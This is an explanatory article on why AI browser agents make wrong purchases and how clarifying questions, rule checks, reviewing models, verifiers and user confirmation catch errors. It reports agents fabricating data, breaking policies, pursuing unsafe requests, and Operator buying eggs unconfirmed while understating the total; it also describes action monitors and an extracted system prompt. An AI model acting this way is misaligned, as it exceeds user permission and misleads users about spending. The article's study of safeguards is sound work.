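Voting would still help against some errors. If the model occasionally reads 14 May as 15 May, taking the most common answer from a few fresh readings of the same screenshot will usually correct the mistake. These extra readings carry little risk because the agent hasn't clicked on anything yet.

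Voting makes things worse when most copies of the model share the same false belief. Suppose 80% of them wrongly assume a Flex fare is refundable. A single copy would be right 20% of the time. If an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the right answer wins only about 1.5% of the time, because 1/(1 + 4^3) = 1/65. Asking more copies would lower that further. The agent needs to open another page and read the airline's fare rules.

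## What do instructions and websites leave undecided?

Google launched auto browse, Chrome's agent function, in January 2026 for tasks such as shopping and comparing hotel prices, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). In a test for Wired, the agent responded to a request for concert tickets by choosing two seats in separate rows. A friend buying the tickets would have known that two people going to a concert usually want to sit together. But the agent did what the request said, so on a strict reading it made no error.

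Common sense would have been enough to choose the seats. Other gaps are harder to fill. A user's past bookings may show that she prefers the aisle, but only she knows whether her mother is coming this time. Sometimes the request is complete but the website leaves out information, such as whether a hotel's nightly rate includes tax.

Better reasoning can't settle everything that instructions and websites leave undecided. If 70% of the users who make the same request want a window seat and 30% want an aisle seat, an agent that has to choose without knowing more will be wrong for at least 30% of them. It can get below that error rate only by finding out more or by not choosing.

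### Do agents ask when they should?

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and Ohio State University, tested this on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The researchers wrote 130 incomplete requests, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", and gave each agent a log of 3,051 things the phone's fictional owner had done. In that example, the log shows which restaurant the owner means, but the agent has to ask about the time and the number of guests. Agents could ask questions at any point, and a language model playing the owner would answer.

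Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven models, carried out 91.6% of the required operations, such as making a reservation, but got every detail right in only 47.7% of the tasks. It asked for 44% of the details that only the owner knew, while the other six models asked for 11 to 26%. Between 23% and 40% of the agents' questions were unnecessary.

Some agents noticed that a detail was missing and guessed anyway. In its written reasoning, one model, Qwen3.8-27B, often raised the possibility of asking and then gave reasons not to. Other agents never noticed the gap. When the owner requested a round trip without giving dates, one agent left the app's pre-filled dates in place. An instruction to ask when unsure won't help an agent that doesn't notice a detail is missing.

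Ning and colleagues made guessing harder than it often is in real life. Where possible, they chose hidden details that differed from the app's defaults, so an agent that accepted the defaults would usually fail.

In another test, the agents guessed well. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents simulated copies of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps, and video from a camera worn by the user. In 28 tasks, the request could refer to more than one thing in the video. Six models attempted these tasks in two versions, and none asked a question in more than two of the 28. Yet GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model from October 2026, ended with the right item in 23 tasks after asking only once.

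Chen and colleagues then reviewed 78 successful runs by the four best models. In 69 of them, the agent chose an item while the request could still be read in at least two ways that called for different items. A test that checks only the final cart counts these runs as successes, although the agent had no good grounds for its choice. The models asked more often in a set of longer tasks, where Gemini 3.8 Flash asked for and received a clarification in 26 of 68 cases, and a DeepSeek model did so in nine.

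### Contradictory and impossible requests

An agent may also receive a request that it can't or shouldn't carry out as worded. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) use "blind goal-directedness" to mean an agent's tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks on a desktop computer, 30 of each type in the table. A language model judged whether the agent set out to do the undesirable thing and whether it finished. The figures in the table are averages for nine models.

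| Type of task | Agent set out to do it | Agent finished it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful only in context | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible | 87.4% | 28.9% |

In one ambiguous task, the user asked the agent to run a script that tidies up a folder. The folder contained two scripts, and agents often picked one by its name without reading it, and running it deleted all the files. In other tasks, agents invented email addresses or the amount of a money transfer.

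One contradictory request was to protect confidential files by giving every user of the computer full access to them. An impossible one was to reserve 20,000 gigabytes on a 54-gigabyte disk. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that this was unrealistic, then tried it because the user had asked. The completion rate is lowest for tasks of this type partly because nearly half of them can't be completed.

Telling the agents to pause and reflect before each step considerably reduced blind goal-directedness in some models. Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%. But with a similar prompt, o4-mini reasoned that full access was insecure and recommended a safer setting, then applied the insecure one anyway.

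Shayegani and colleagues refined their tasks until they reliably provoked this behaviour, so the average of 80.8% across all tasks doesn't measure how often agents err in ordinary use. The models tested are also more than a year old. In Ning and colleagues' newer test, agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the owner's preferred option was unavailable. Current agents therefore seem to stop and ask when they meet an obvious obstacle, but they have more trouble when there isn't one.

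### Limits the user forgot to mention

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in 48 tasks that agents carried out with software tools, not in a browser. In each request, the researchers removed or made vague either the goal, the background information, or the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. They ran five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total.

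When the goal was unclear, the share of completed tasks fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, it fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that met the constraints fell by 73.0 points. An agent without a clear goal gets stuck and may then ask, while one that doesn't know about a constraint can work normally and break it. For example, leaving "refundable" out of a flight request makes the booking easier because more fares qualify, including nonrefundable ones.

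Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. To estimate the effect of answers, Huang and colleagues replaced each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete request. By this estimate, answers would have recovered some of the unfinished work, but most of the broken constraints would have remained because the agents rarely asked about them. The 73-point fall comes partly from the test's design, since the researchers held agents to rules they hadn't seen and gave them tools that broke those rules. Users can't count on an agent to discover their unstated limits, so they should include them in the request.

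### When a question is worth asking

An agent that asked about everything would make few wrong guesses, but the user might as well do the task alone. Let c be the user's lost time and annoyance from a question, L the loss from a wrong purchase, and p the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong. If the user's answer would settle the choice, the agent should ask when p × L is greater than c, or p > c/L.

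*Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), a study of shopping agents, includes a prompt in which a refused purchase uses up twice as much of the shopper's patience as a question. By that ratio, the agent should ask only if its guess is more likely wrong than right. This is reasonable when the shopper can refuse the product. But if a wrong guess would waste 430 dollars on a non-refundable ticket, and a question takes a dollar's worth of the user's time, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1/430, or about 0.2%. It should then ask about almost any detail that it isn't sure of.

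The formula's reliability depends on how accurately the agent estimates p. An agent that accepts pre-filled dates without noticing them acts as if p were zero.

Ning and colleagues added a phase before the task in which the agent had to look for gaps in the request and ask about them. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, and it asked for 85% of the details that only the owner knew, up from 26%. But more than half of its questions were now unnecessary. By these figures, it asked about one unnecessary question per task, up from one in every seven tasks, or roughly six more for each additional task it got right. For Qwen3.8-27B, the increase was three or four per additional success.

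Answering six needless questions is worthwhile to avoid booking the wrong flight, but not to avoid buying the wrong brand of yoghurt. An agent that treats both purchases alike will therefore ask too little about the flight or too much about the yoghurt.

Asking more questions doesn't always improve results, either. *EComAgentBench* (2026) tests shopping agents on tasks where the user reveals some details only when asked. GPT-5.4 asked a question in every task, almost always near the start. Claude Opus 4.6 searched more, asked in only 10 to 20% of tasks, and had the highest accuracy, 57.1%. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as agents asked more, partly because irrelevant answers cluttered the information they worked from.

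Training can make agents better at deciding when to ask. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague requests, but it still misjudged whether a question was needed in 16% of all cases. The test used written requests outside a browser.

### When a shop's pages don't settle the purchase

A user who specifies everything can still end up with the wrong purchase because the shop has left out information. Most benchmarks compare agents on the same websites. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI, instead examines whether shops' own pages contain enough information to carry out purchase instructions written for the study.

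The study divides each instruction into seven conditions: the item, the configuration or dates, the full price compared with the budget, availability, the cancellation or return terms, the identity of the seller, and where to turn if something goes wrong. Each condition receives one of three ratings:

- Determinate: the merchant's pages settle the point, and nothing on them conflicts with it.
- Indeterminate: the pages are readable but don't settle the point.
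- Unknown: the assessor couldn't read the relevant pages.

A condition can be determinate but not met. For example, if a website plainly states that a room is non-refundable, the room does not meet the condition of a user who needs a refundable one. An agent can confirm a purchase as suitable only if all seven conditions are determinate and met.

The researchers tried one instruction at each of four large merchants on 29 September 2026. None could be confirmed.

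| Merchant | Determinate conditions | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6 of 7 | One page promised cancellation without penalty within 24 hours, while another said part of the fare was not refundable |
| Resort | 6 of 7 | The nightly rate included a mandatory charge, but the page didn't explain how tax applied |
| Subscription with equipment | 3 of 7 | Among other things, the equipment price, shipping and tax didn't appear before the order process |
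| Hotel | 5 of 7 | A nightly fee appeared for the default dates but not the requested ones, and the cancellation terms came only with the confirmation |

In the airline example, an agent could open the fare rules, read both pages carefully, and still not know how much the user would get back.

For a larger sample, a program applied fixed rules to the pages of 330 merchants with online stores. The instruction was to buy one item for delivery to a New York address, with a budget 25% above the displayed price. In the main version of the test, the program could determine the full price at only 18 merchants. It rated the price as undetermined at 178, because of tax at 137 and shipping at 41. It couldn't classify the price at the remaining 134, often because it couldn't read the pages.

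### What the 18 of 330 means

Agents might still be able to find out the price at the other 312 shops. The program never opened a cart or checkout, where many shops add tax and shipping before the customer pays. A real agent could go that far and stop if the total was too high.

The program also couldn't use outside knowledge. An agent that knew that sales tax in New York is far below 25% could often have concluded that an item was within budget, provided the shipping cost was clear.

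The ratings are uncertain. When an AI model rechecked 192 of the program's verdicts on prices and terms, it agreed with 62% of them overall and 57% of the failing verdicts. Most of the apparent mistakes made shops look worse than they were. A single AI assistant judged the four large merchants' sites after one visit to each, and it had also helped write the rating rules. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues call the work a pilot and acknowledge that they haven't shown that unclear terms lead to disputes or losses.

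The study is better evidence that such gaps exist than of how common they are. Some of these gaps are legal. Since May 2025, a United States rule has required sellers of short-term lodging and event tickets to display the total price, but they can leave out government charges until shortly before the customer agrees to pay. An agent may therefore be unable to tell from a hotel page that follows the rule whether a stay fits the user's budget.

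### Is this kind of error irreducible?

An agent that must choose immediately with the information it has will keep making errors of this kind, because it cannot reason its way to details that nobody has supplied. But developers can give the agent more information, shops can publish more, and the agent can refuse to buy.

Memory of the user's preferences helps with the first. When Google launched auto browse, it also planned to add a feature called Personal Intelligence to Chrome. Tabriz said in *The new era of browsing* that this would make Chrome's help more relevant to the user's context. If an agent knows that a user chose an aisle seat on nine of her last ten flights, its chance of picking the wrong seat may fall from 30% to around 10%. In Ning and colleagues' test, Qwen3.8-27B correctly filled in 35% of the details that depended on the owner's habits when it had no history, and 63%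 when it had the 50 most relevant events from the log. Giving it the full log didn't improve the result further.

Memory doesn't include what is new about the current task, and it may keep the agent from asking. Qwen3.8-27B asked about 34% of the details only the owner knew, and this fell to 21% as it received more history. Preferences also change, and agents did worse than usual when an owner's recent choices differed from an older habit, such as when the owner switched from window to aisle seats.

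Structured product data, meaning prices and terms in a standard format that software can read, saves the agent from searching long policy pages and makes misreading less likely, but it doesn't make a vague term precise. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues give the example "Returns within 30 days, exceptions apply", which a program can read but can't use to determine whether a particular item is an exception. The data can also be wrong. One of the four large merchants had published unfilled template text as a product name. Most of the gaps at these merchants would disappear if they stated the tax, fees and refund terms in any format. Even perfect product data wouldn't show which of two suitable seats the user wants.

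Declining to buy avoids a wrong purchase even when nobody supplies the missing information. An agent that buys only when every condition is settled will not buy a room with unclear refund terms. Often it can reject an offer without settling every condition. At the resort, the cancellation rule was clear and didn't meet the user's condition, so an agent could have rejected the room without knowing the tax. But based on the pages the researchers saw, an agent this strict would have bought nothing from any of the four merchants, and the user would have had to finish the job or go without.

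An agent also has to detect a gap in its instructions before it can decline to proceed because of it. The agent that kept the pre-filled travel dates did not treat them as undecided, and auto browse had been given no condition about rows. Users don't always notice gaps either. Someone may not realise that they want adjacent seats until the seating plan shows two that are apart, which is one reason to display the choice for approval before payment.

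## Can software checks stop a wrong action in time?

The traveller in the Portland example wanted a refundable return flight on 14 and 17 May for no more than 450 dollars. Even if the agent chooses the wrong flight, a check at the last click on the payment page can prevent the loss. Developers use four main kinds of check. A fixed rule uses ordinary code to compare values such as prices and dates. A restricted tool prevents the agent from taking certain actions. A reviewing model approves or rejects each action before the harness carries it out. A verifier judges the whole run.

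### Fixed rules

A rule check needs a record of what the user authorised, known as a mandate, and a record of what the website is about to sell. The code then compares the two field by field.

| Field | Mandate | Booking page | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Portland, Oregon | Portland, Oregon | Pass |
| Outbound date | 14 May | 14 May | Pass |
| Return date | 17 May | 16 May | Stop |
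| Passengers | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| Total price | 450 dollars or less | 467 dollars | Stop |
| Refundable | Yes | "Flex" | Can't tell |

The comparison doesn't include the agent's reasoning, so a persuasive argument for flying home a day early makes no difference. The same method catches a second seat, an unknown seller or an added insurance policy if the mandate has a field for it. It can't enforce a wish that nobody recorded, such as two seats in the same row. When a value is missing, as with the refund terms here, the developer must either let the order through or stop every order with unclear terms, including many good ones.

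Either record can also be wrong. If a language model writes the mandate and interprets "return flight" as only the flight home, the code will approve the wrong ticket. The other record depends on the harness reading the total reliably from booking pages that differ from site to site. If the harness gets the total from the agent instead, the rule checks a figure that may contain the agent's own mistake.

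*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), published shortly before the launch of auto browse, describes a few fixed rules that Google uses in Chrome. The agent must ask the user before it opens any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals. It must also ask before signing in with a saved password, which the model can't read directly. These rules control where the agent goes, so they wouldn't detect the agent entering a wrong date on an airline's website.

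### Restricted tools

A developer can replace free clicking with a command such as "book flight" that has fields for the cities, dates and maximum price. The command might allow only one passenger and offer no way to add insurance. The agent no longer uses the calendar, so it can't click the neighbouring day by accident.

An agent can still enter the wrong date or quantity. In Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's study, an agent added nine units instead of one. A quantity limit would have stopped it, but would also have hindered a customer who wanted nine.

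Vardanyan argues that developers should build specialised agents with limits enforced in code, rather than general ones that rely on a model's judgement to stay safe. His main concern is prompt injection, but those limits also restrict the harm an agent can do by mistake. His agent completed about 85% of the 53 challenges in WebGames, a browsing benchmark, compared with roughly 50% for earlier agents and 95.7% for people. The result supports the design of his harness, but it doesn't show that specialised agents make fewer wrong purchases, because WebGames tests a wide range of browsing skills.

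Chrome has a looser restriction, which limits the agent to websites relevant to the task. In the full design, the agent can click and type on some of these sites but can only read others. The first version has a single list of sites where the agent can both read and act. This could keep the agent off an unrelated shop's site, but it wouldn't prevent the agent from buying the wrong shirt from the shop the user intended.

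### A second model that reviews each action

Chrome also has a reviewing model, the User Alignment Critic, which Google built with Gemini, the same model family that plans the agent's actions. After the planning model proposes an action, the critic checks whether the action serves the user's goal and can veto it. After a veto, the planning model receives feedback and tries again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

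According to Parker, the critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. The main purpose of this design is to keep an attacker's hidden text from reaching the critic directly, but it also limits the critic's ability to catch ordinary errors. If the metadata included the date, the critic could detect that the agent had chosen 16 May. The evidence that a Flex fare is non-refundable, however, is on the airline's page, which the critic can't read. Parker doesn't specify what the metadata contains or give any accuracy figures.

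Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of such a check in *When Actions Go Off-Task*. Their system, DeAction, receives the user's task, a short summary of the earlier steps, the current screenshot and the proposed action, but not the agent's reasoning. A quick check approves obviously suitable actions. For the rest, a model looks for injected instructions, works out what the action does, predicts its result and compares that with the user's goal.

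The researchers tested DeAction on 2,264 steps from runs on computers and websites. People had labelled 1,000 steps as misaligned, meaning they followed an attacker's instructions, caused harm by mistake or had nothing to do with the task. With its best model, DeAction caught 76.8% of the misaligned steps, and 89.9% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply it also flagged about 7% of the correct steps, which would mean three or four false alarms in a booking of 50 correct steps.

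In a separate breakdown by type, DeAction caught about 90% of attacks, 74% of harmful mistakes and 68% of irrelevant actions. Even the 74% figure is weak evidence of how well it would catch wrong purchases. To get enough harmful mistakes, the researchers inserted some using 13 templates, such as deleting a file or changing the network settings, and none of the templates involves buying anything. They also accepted any step that was a genuine attempt to advance the task, even an unsuccessful one, so a click on the wrong day in a calendar might well pass.

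DeAction also misreads the screen, as agents do. In one case, it mistook a correct click on the "Slide" menu of a presentation program for one on "Window" and rejected it. In another, it predicted that a click would change a document's formatting, but the click opened the print dialog.

Ning and colleagues then let DeAction supervise three agents on ordinary OSWorld tasks with no attacker, using a faster model. DeAction flagged about 16% of all steps. These alarms did little harm because the agent received an explanation and could propose another action, and about 61% of the flagged steps passed after one revision. But the agents didn't clearly become more successful. One agent's success rate fell by 2.2 percentage points, while the other two agents' rates rose by 4.7 and 0.6 points. The researchers took the rates without DeAction from a public leaderboard instead of rerunning the agents,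 so differences this small are weak evidence of any effect. The check added about seven seconds per step, or about six minutes for a 50-step booking.

### Judging the whole run

A verifier has more evidence than a reviewing model because it can examine the full record of the agent's run. But to stop a wrong purchase, the software running the agent has to pause at the payment page and have the verifier check the run up to that point.

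The most accurate published verifier for browser agents may be the Universal Verifier, which Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, developed at Microsoft. It works in several steps:

1. A language model turns the task into a list of criteria. It hasn't yet received the run, so it can't fit the criteria to what the agent did.
2. The verifier rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's claims, the screenshot takes precedence.
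3. A separate pass looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an additional item in the cart.
4. The verifier gives a score for how well the agent carried out the task and a yes-or-no verdict on whether the user got the desired result.

The researchers compared it with two older verifiers on 140 runs labelled by Microsoft's annotators and 106 labelled by another company's annotators. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which people labelled 1,019 runs on websites, phones and desktop computers, and 27 models then judged the same runs. Each model received the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's thoughts and actions. The table includes the most accurate of the 27, Claude Opus 4.8.

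| Verifier | Test | Failed runs passed | Good runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | Microsoft, 140 runs | 45% | 24% |
| WebJudge | Microsoft, 140 runs | 22% | 33% |
| Universal Verifier | Microsoft, 140 runs | 1% | 32% |
| Universal Verifier | Outside annotators, 106 runs | 8% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSReward, all runs | 11% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSReward, 284 hard runs | 30% | 30% |

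The Universal Verifier lets very few failures through, but it rejects almost a third of the good runs. The 1% rate of missed failures is uncertain because the reported rates imply that only about 60 of the 140 runs were failures, so one more miss would have raised it by nearly two percentage points. All 246 runs also came from the same small agent, Fara-7B.

The human labels aren't perfect either. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the outside annotators changed about 17% of their verdicts on whether a run had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. They had probably overlooked real errors in many of these runs, though the verifier's reasoning may also have swayed them.

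Reported success rates depend heavily on the choice of verifier. An agent using GPT-5 completed 90.6% of the tasks according to the WebVoyager benchmark's own judge, but only 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier.

Awadallah and colleagues selected training runs on live websites for the Fara-1.5 models using the Universal Verifier's score for how well the agent had worked, and accepted scores of 0.8 or higher. Two other verifiers checked whether the run was efficient and whether the agent had asked for permission where it should have. The run with the wrong job in Verona scored 0.94, so it would have passed the first check. A developer who wants to prevent wrong purchases should therefore use the verdict on the result.

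On six websites it had built, the team could compare the database before and after each run. This gave much better evidence than screenshots, but a language model still had to decide whether the changes matched the task.

In two thirds of the wrong verdicts in the OSReward test, the judge accepted an unfinished task. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the judges' reliance on the agent's own account. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered the judges' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the choice of screenshots changed it by less than half a point. Removing only the thoughts lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, so the judges seem to depend more on the list of actions than on the thoughts.

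Human annotators had disagreed on most of the hard runs. Opus 4.8 judged 69.7% of the hard runs correctly, which is no better than rejecting every run, since about 70% had failed. The judges were also worse at catching failures that depended on reading the screen, such as a misread date or fare, than planning failures, which were often apparent from the text.

Using Opus 4.8 to judge all 1,019 runs cost about $100, or about ten cents per run. Sun and colleagues consider this too expensive for training, which can require millions of verdicts. For a purchase, though, ten cents is little compared with a wasted $430 ticket.

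### Why half of the stops can be false alarms

Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders and 5% of them are wrong. A checker catches 90% of the wrong orders but also stops 5% of the good ones. It stops 45 of the 50 wrong orders and lets five through, so the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. It also stops about 48 of the 950 good orders, so about half of its stops are false alarms.

The share of a checker's stops that are false alarms is f(1 − e) / (f(1 − e) + ce), where e is the share of orders that are wrong, c is the share of wrong orders the checker catches, and f is the share of good orders it stops. This share rises as the agent improves and e falls. If only 1% of orders are wrong, the same checker stops about 50 good orders for every nine wrong ones, so roughly 85% of its stops are false alarms.

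The measured rates give worse results. If Opus 4.8 judged orders as accurately as it judged all the OSReward runs, it would stop 44 of the 50 wrong orders and 85 good ones, so two thirds of the stops would be false alarms. The Universal Verifier, with its rates from the 106 runs, would stop 46 wrong orders and about 295 good ones. These are rough estimates because neither test consisted of ordinary purchases.

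A stricter checker usually catches more wrong actions but also rejects more correct ones, and a more lenient checker does the reverse. InferAct, one of the older methods that Ning and colleagues tested, caught 96% of the misaligned steps with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only by flagging most of the steps it examined, including about 81% of the good ones. In the test on 140 runs, giving the WebVoyager judge a newer model cut the share of failed runs it passed from 45% to 10% but raised the share of good runs it rejected from 24% to 44%.

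*E-valuator* (2025) describes a statistical method for turning a verifier's step-by-step scores into alarms. The developer sets the maximum acceptable probability of flagging a successful run, and the method keeps false alarms within that limit. It doesn't guarantee to catch a given share of failures. If the verifier's scores can't separate good runs from bad ones, a system with a low limit on false alarms will miss many failures.

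How strict a check should be depends on what happens after it stops an action. A false alarm delays the agent by only a few seconds if the agent just has to think again, but if the harness cancels a ticket order, the fare may sell out before the user notices.

### Why a second checker adds less than expected

If two checkers made their mistakes independently, adding a second one that also catches 90% of wrong orders would reduce the error rate tenfold again, from 0.5% to 0.05%. In practice, different language models often miss the same wrong orders, so the reduction would usually be smaller.

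OSReward provides the most relevant evidence because its judges reviewed agents' runs. Sun and colleagues measured agreement between the top judges using Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of judges averaged about 0.71. Accurate judges will often agree even if their errors are unrelated, so this figure alone doesn't show that they make the same mistakes. But if each judge is wrong on about 10% of the runs, a kappa of 0.71 implies that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about a third of the time, compared with a tenth if their errors were independent.

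If the same held for missed errors, the second checker would catch about two thirds of the wrong orders that got past the first, and the error rate would fall to about 0.17%, more than three times the expected 0.05%. The second checker would also add its own false alarms.

Studies in other fields have found the same tendency:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on standard tests and found that they often gave the same answer when both were wrong. More accurate models shared more of their errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly known connection between them.
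- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on average, the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model managed 90.5%.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasts can go wrong together simply because an event surprises everyone, and the human figures come from other research, so the difference may be smaller than it seems.

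Having several judges vote helps little. In OSReward, a majority vote of the top three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone. For 99% of the runs, at least one judge in the pool was right, but the votes alone didn't show which one.

Disagreement among checkers is still a useful warning. To build a training set, Sun and colleagues kept only the runs on which several strong judges reached almost the same verdict, about 85% of those judged. A browser agent could similarly go ahead with an order only when its checkers agree that it is correct, and refer the others to the user. This wouldn't catch an error that all the checkers share.

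### The price of strict limits

A rule that compares two dates can fail because of a missing field or a badly written mandate, but a fare name that sounds refundable cannot mislead it. Adding such a rule to a language model therefore usually gives more protection than adding a second language model. The rule also gives the same result every time, whereas the judges in OSReward changed 6 to 9% of their verdicts when researchers repeated the test with some randomness in the models' output.

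A rule has these advantages only if the software enforces it. Writing it into the agent's instructions isn't enough, as Levy, Wiesel and colleagues at IBM (2024) showed in *ST-WebAgentBench*. Their benchmark has 375 tasks in business software, including a shop's administration pages and a customer database. Each task comes with policies, such as asking the user before deleting a record or never inventing missing data. The agents received the policies as text with every new page, but nothing stopped them from breaking one.

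Three agents completed an average of 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a breach. In most breaches, the agent acted without required permission, made up data or went beyond its instructions. The agents completed 18.2% of the tasks without a breach when one policy applied, but only 7.1% when five or more did. The number of policies had little effect on how many tasks they completed overall, so the drop came mainly from more breaches.

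All three agents used GPT-4o, so the numbers are out of date. The benchmark may also count some harmless behaviour as a breach, because it checks an agent's request for permission against a required wording. Some policies cover attacks rather than the agent's own mistakes.

If code had blocked every breach, the agents would probably have completed between 15.0% and 24.3% of the tasks. They would have completed 15.0% if they gave up whenever they were blocked, and 24.3% if they always found a permitted way to finish. Enforcement would therefore have reduced task completion by at most about nine percentage points, as long as the rules were right. But a rule such as "never delete records" also blocks a deletion the user wants, and a list of approved shops excludes a cheaper shop that nobody has added.

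Narrow tools limit an agent to fewer tasks. Someone has to build a flight-booking command for every airline or booking site, or persuade the site to provide one, and then maintain it. An agent with only such commands can't book a room on a small guesthouse's own website, which is the kind of task people want a general browser agent for.

Microsoft's Fara models show a drawback of blocking irreversible actions. The company trained the earlier Fara-7B to stop at steps such as the final payment, so users had to finish every purchase themselves. Awadallah and colleagues wanted the newer models to complete these steps once the user approved. But they had also barred the agent that produced their training examples from taking irreversible actions on live websites, so it could not demonstrate a real purchase. This was one reason they built six websites of their own, where the agent could send emails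 and make bookings without affecting anyone.

Developers can partly avoid this drawback by letting the agent search freely and restricting only the payment. The agent could then visit the guesthouse's website and choose a room, but it would have to pay through a tool that compares the booking with the mandate. One payment tool could work on many sites, although it would still need a reliable way to read each site's dates, total and refund terms.

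## Does asking the user to confirm catch what remains?

Some wrong orders will get past the rules and verifiers, so developers also have the agent ask the user for confirmation. Before a consequential action, the agent describes what it is about to do and waits for approval. If the agent in the Portland example stops at the payment page, the traveller can notice that the return flight leaves on 16 May instead of 17 May and refuse to pay.

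### When the agent has to stop

OpenAI sorted Operator's actions by how much harm they could do and how easy they were to reverse. Searching for shoes needed no approval, but completing the purchase did, because the wrong pair would waste the user's money or at least their time. Operator also had to ask before sending an email or deleting a calendar event, and it refused some tasks, such as buying or selling shares.

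The exact rule became public when Johann Rehberger obtained a copy of Operator's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. As Willison quotes it in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, the agent must ask for "final confirmation before the final step of any task with external side effects", including purchases, deletions, appointments and messages. The rule continues: "Do not confirm before adding items to a cart, or other intermediate steps."

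The user therefore gets one question per order instead of dozens, but it comes at the end, when they have to spot any mistakes from the whole run at once. The rule is also only text and can't force the model to stop, like the written policies that agents repeatedly broke in ST-WebAgentBench.

On some sites, such as email services, OpenAI went further and required the user to supervise. In this "watch mode", Operator paused as soon as the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a similar mode for Operator's successor. Once that agent had signed in to an email or bank account in its visual browser, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the run.

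With later models, OpenAI split the rule in two. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model follows a company-wide policy for high-risk actions and a separate confirmation policy that developers can adapt to their own products. OpenAI can correct a bad rule quickly, without retraining the model. But two agents that use the same model may ask for confirmation at different points, depending on who built them.

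### The 31-dollar eggs

In February 2025, the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" (the NZ Herald reprinted his article). Operator needed him to sign in to his grocery delivery accounts so it could search the shops. He didn't think about the credit cards saved there, which Operator could now use.

Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a minimum order of $20. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart instead. He then walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him that he had just made a purchase.

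The eggs cost $13.19, more than twice the Mercato price. Delivery added $7.99, the service fee $4, priority handling $3, a tip $3 and the bag 25 cents. The total was $31.43, the amount recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Operator reported a total of $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page obscured some of the fees.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so this was probably not the only case. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations, but didn't explain why the agent had turned a search into an order. Fowler's remark about adding eggs may have contributed, since an agent could take it as permission to shop.

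Watch mode evidently didn't cover Instacart, because Operator kept going after Fowler had left. If Operator had asked him to confirm the order using the total it later reported, he would have seen $19.68 and might have approved an order that actually cost $31.43.

### How often agents ask when they should

OpenAI measures recall, the share of tasks calling for a confirmation on which its agents ask for one. In the first test, which had 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked 92% of the time. OpenAI repeated the test after replacing Operator's original GPT-4o model with one based on o3, a reasoning model, and recall was 94% (OpenAI, 2025).

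| Agent or model | Date | General or average rate | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (GPT-4o) | January 2025 | 92% | not listed | not listed |
| Operator (o3) | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | not listed |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

The general rate has barely changed in 18 months, although the figures aren't strictly comparable. With 607 tasks, chance alone could move the result by about two percentage points either way. In July 2025, OpenAI listed slightly lower rates for the two versions of Operator, 90.8% and 92.1%. It also called ChatGPT agent's 91% an underestimate because many of the recorded failures weren't real. The general category for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 may cover different actions from the original 20 categories.

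Agents ask for confirmation most reliably before payments, but GPT-5.6 Sol still asked only 98% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't report how many payments the test included, so the drop could be noise.

Recall also doesn't count unnecessary questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100% on all these tests, but its users would soon stop reading the questions.

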